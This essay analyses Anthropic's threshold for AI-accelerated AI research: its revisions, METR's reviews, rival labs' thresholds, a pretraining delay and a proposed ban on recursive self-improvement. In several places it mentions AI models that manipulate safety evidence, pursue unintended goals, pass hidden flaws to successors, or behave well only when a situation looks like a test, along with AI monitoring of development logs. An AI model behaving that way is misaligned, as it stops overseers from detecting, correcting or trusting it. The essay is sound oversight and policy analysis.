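The July version also ruled out counting AI's help if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose good ideas have become so scarce that progress would run at 80% of its old pace without AI, but runs at 1.7 times the old pace with it. AI has more than doubled the pace (1.7 / 0.8 ≈ 2.1), but the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that if AI mostly offsets a slowdown, progress may continue steadily instead of running away. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but the test is a poor guide to how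 much a company depends on AI. The company in this example would owe more than half its progress to AI, so a hidden flaw in its models could already seriously damage their successors.

### What crossing it requires

Anthropic says that for models at this level it will carry out ambitious security research projects and keep logs of all critical AI development, which AI will search for signs of trouble from employees or other AI systems. It will also assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings. It wants its own staff to become better at breaking its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought in August that the company was not close to finishing all of this, and that even finishing it would not be enough.

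Crossing the threshold also gives outsiders more access to Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold and the removals would prevent readers from judging the risk, it must show an almost complete version to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer then publishes an assessment, including whether the removals were justified.

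But crossing the threshold does not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop training models. The company commits to delays in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses it. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation seems likely soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have released major results within days of each other, so Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead.

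Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry, including security that could withstand skilled government hackers and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. It warns that AI may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, so reviewers should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. But it says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors do not.

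### From entry-level researchers to the whole staff

The policy once set a much lower bar for replacing researchers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its changes:

| Version | Test of research ability |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | AI can fully automate entry-level research, with a higher level for dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
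| April 2026 | As before, but explicitly about progress in AI's capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | As before, but AI that only offsets a slowdown does not count |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research. It admitted that such automation was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. Instead of an entry-level test, the current version has a test for whether AI could replace the entire research staff.

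Under the old test, Anthropic would have had to explain the risks from models pursuing unintended goals once a model could automate entry-level research. After the change, the company covers those risks in its regular reports. The bigger loss was a pledge to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic had promised to stop at a certain threshold unless it could be sure its AI would be safe. An executive said it made no sense to commit to this alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

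### The disputed doubling

Anthropic's February risk report put the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research at "very low". In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR found that much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace entry-level researchers, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This matters more than usual because each person made up 6% of the sample.

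METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered models as of 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. Anthropic found that AI was speeding up the company's research but had not doubled the pace of progress. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models.

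Much of the uncertainty was about Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for coding and for generating training data but did not plan to release. On the company's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. It did much better than Mythos 5 on CoBench, scoring 62.8% to 50.3%. CoBench tests whether models can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

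CoBench is closer to real research than most benchmarks, and it leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. But people had already identified the problems it includes as worth solving, so it tests little of the judgment involved in choosing what to work on. A model could therefore score 85% and still be unable to replace a research leader.

Anthropic described a doubling in the pace of progress as a "potential early warning". Its worst case is a feedback loop that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A doubled pace may be fairly close to the low end of that range. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, as in the policy's example, a thousandfold gain requires about 3.1 times the normal pace, because 9^3.1 is roughly 1,000. A ten-billionfold gain requires about 10.5 times. A company whose pace had doubled would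 therefore need to speed up by only about another half to reach the low end.

On 5 November METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, argued the next day that Anthropic had crossed it. She pointed out that Anthropic had said that week, in its filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

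METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, which is too close to 2 to settle the matter by itself. But Anthropic's wording favours Cotra's view, because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one and requires only that automation plausibly caused much of it. In November, progress was already near twice the old pace with no obvious bottleneck ahead, so it would have been hard not to expect a doubling.

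The case that the company had crossed the threshold in July is weaker. Mowshowitz notes that in late September Anthropic still estimated only that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. The baseline is also debatable. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier stretch of at least three generations. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within that period, its acceleration by the policy's standard would be lower.

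Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. If a model seems dangerous without crossing one, he expects the company to act anyway. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a model is about to break them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

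### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine tests of ability with tests of speed. Their policies from 2025 set these thresholds:

| Company | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Help to researchers, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Ability beyond the best people |
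| OpenAI, "Critical" (alternative) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Observed acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, automation | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI | Replacement at similar cost |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating" compared with the past | Observed acceleration |

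OpenAI's lower level requires only competent engineering help, which AI could provide long before it had elite research taste. The higher level applies very late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months of progress at that year's pace, possibly before OpenAI had decided that the acceleration was sustained. But OpenAI's commitment at that level is stronger than Anthropic's at its own threshold, because OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

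Google's automation test is ambiguous because "any team" could mean a single team, perhaps engineers with well-specified tasks, or every team at the company. The first reading would set a much lower bar than replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, and the second would set a similar one. Google's acceleration test doesn't specify how much acceleration is substantial, although the February 2025 version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

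### Ability or acceleration

A test of ability should in principle give more warning than a measure of acceleration, because a company can test a model before its researchers start using it. Acceleration shows up only in the models they build afterwards.

Full replacement is a poor early warning because research can speed up a great deal first. Anthropic may have crossed the acceleration threshold when its best model on CoBench was still more than 20 points short of the score it associates with replacing its staff. The replacement test alone would have given Anthropic no warning. A test for matching elite researchers would have the same problem, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure elite research taste. Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's work on public models that even ordinary skills are becoming harder to test.

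Measured acceleration in AI progress is a more direct indicator of the danger than whether AI has research taste. It includes the effects of models that are only competent, of running thousands of them at once, and of good researchers using them well. A company can also tell that its models are improving twice as fast without settling whether they have taste.

The delay is a serious weakness. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's capability index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. At those rates, a new model released one month after a sudden doubling would be only about 1.2 points above the old trend. If models typically land three points above or below the trend anyway, the extra progress would take about two and a half months to stand out, and longer to confirm. METR published its view of the July models almost four months after the date it was judging. At twice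 the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

Acceleration is still the better trigger, but it should take effect sooner. If Anthropic's pace doubled smoothly over the year to October 2026, it passed 1.5 times the old rate in about May. A first threshold at that level could have started the external review and extra security work about five months before the doubling. It would also cause more false alarms, because a small acceleration is harder to distinguish from chance. The first duties should therefore be useful even if the alarm is false. Anthropic's policy already suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible.

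Tests of ability would then help most in predicting the next acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's models could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. If a new model could, its developer would have good reason to expect faster progress before any index showed it, and Anthropic's rule already covers progress that the company expects.

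### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

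Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they have and use those improvements in the delayed model.

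As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This too would slow the company only slightly. If each new model made research 10% faster than the one before, working with the old model for two weeks would delay progress by a little over one day.

The wait could still be worthwhile because it gives staff time to look for flaws before a model helps build its successor. By August Anthropic was already reviewing models before using them widely inside the company, but Mowshowitz reports that this review was much shorter than the one before a public release. Two weeks may be enough to catch obvious misbehaviour, but probably not to catch a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test.

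The value of the six weeks also depends on how Anthropic uses them. Better security would make its methods harder to steal, which would be useful for much longer than three days, but Christiano thinks the job needs more than six weeks.

### A proposed ban on recursive self-improvement

A law could bind all American companies, which would partly answer Anthropic's objection to slowing down alone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published in *Reason* magazine in November 2026, objects that the bill would cover existing systems. It also reports that Casar has since called a narrower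 ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

The narrower ban would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says its threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but that this has been hard to test for in practice. It revised the wording in April and again in July. If the law covered any AI that helped build a better one, it would already apply to Claude, which writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. If it covered only AI that did all the research without people, companies could make their research several times faster before breaking it. A limit on measured acceleration would fall between the two, but regulators could enforce it only if they saw the internal data that Anthropic removed from METR's report.
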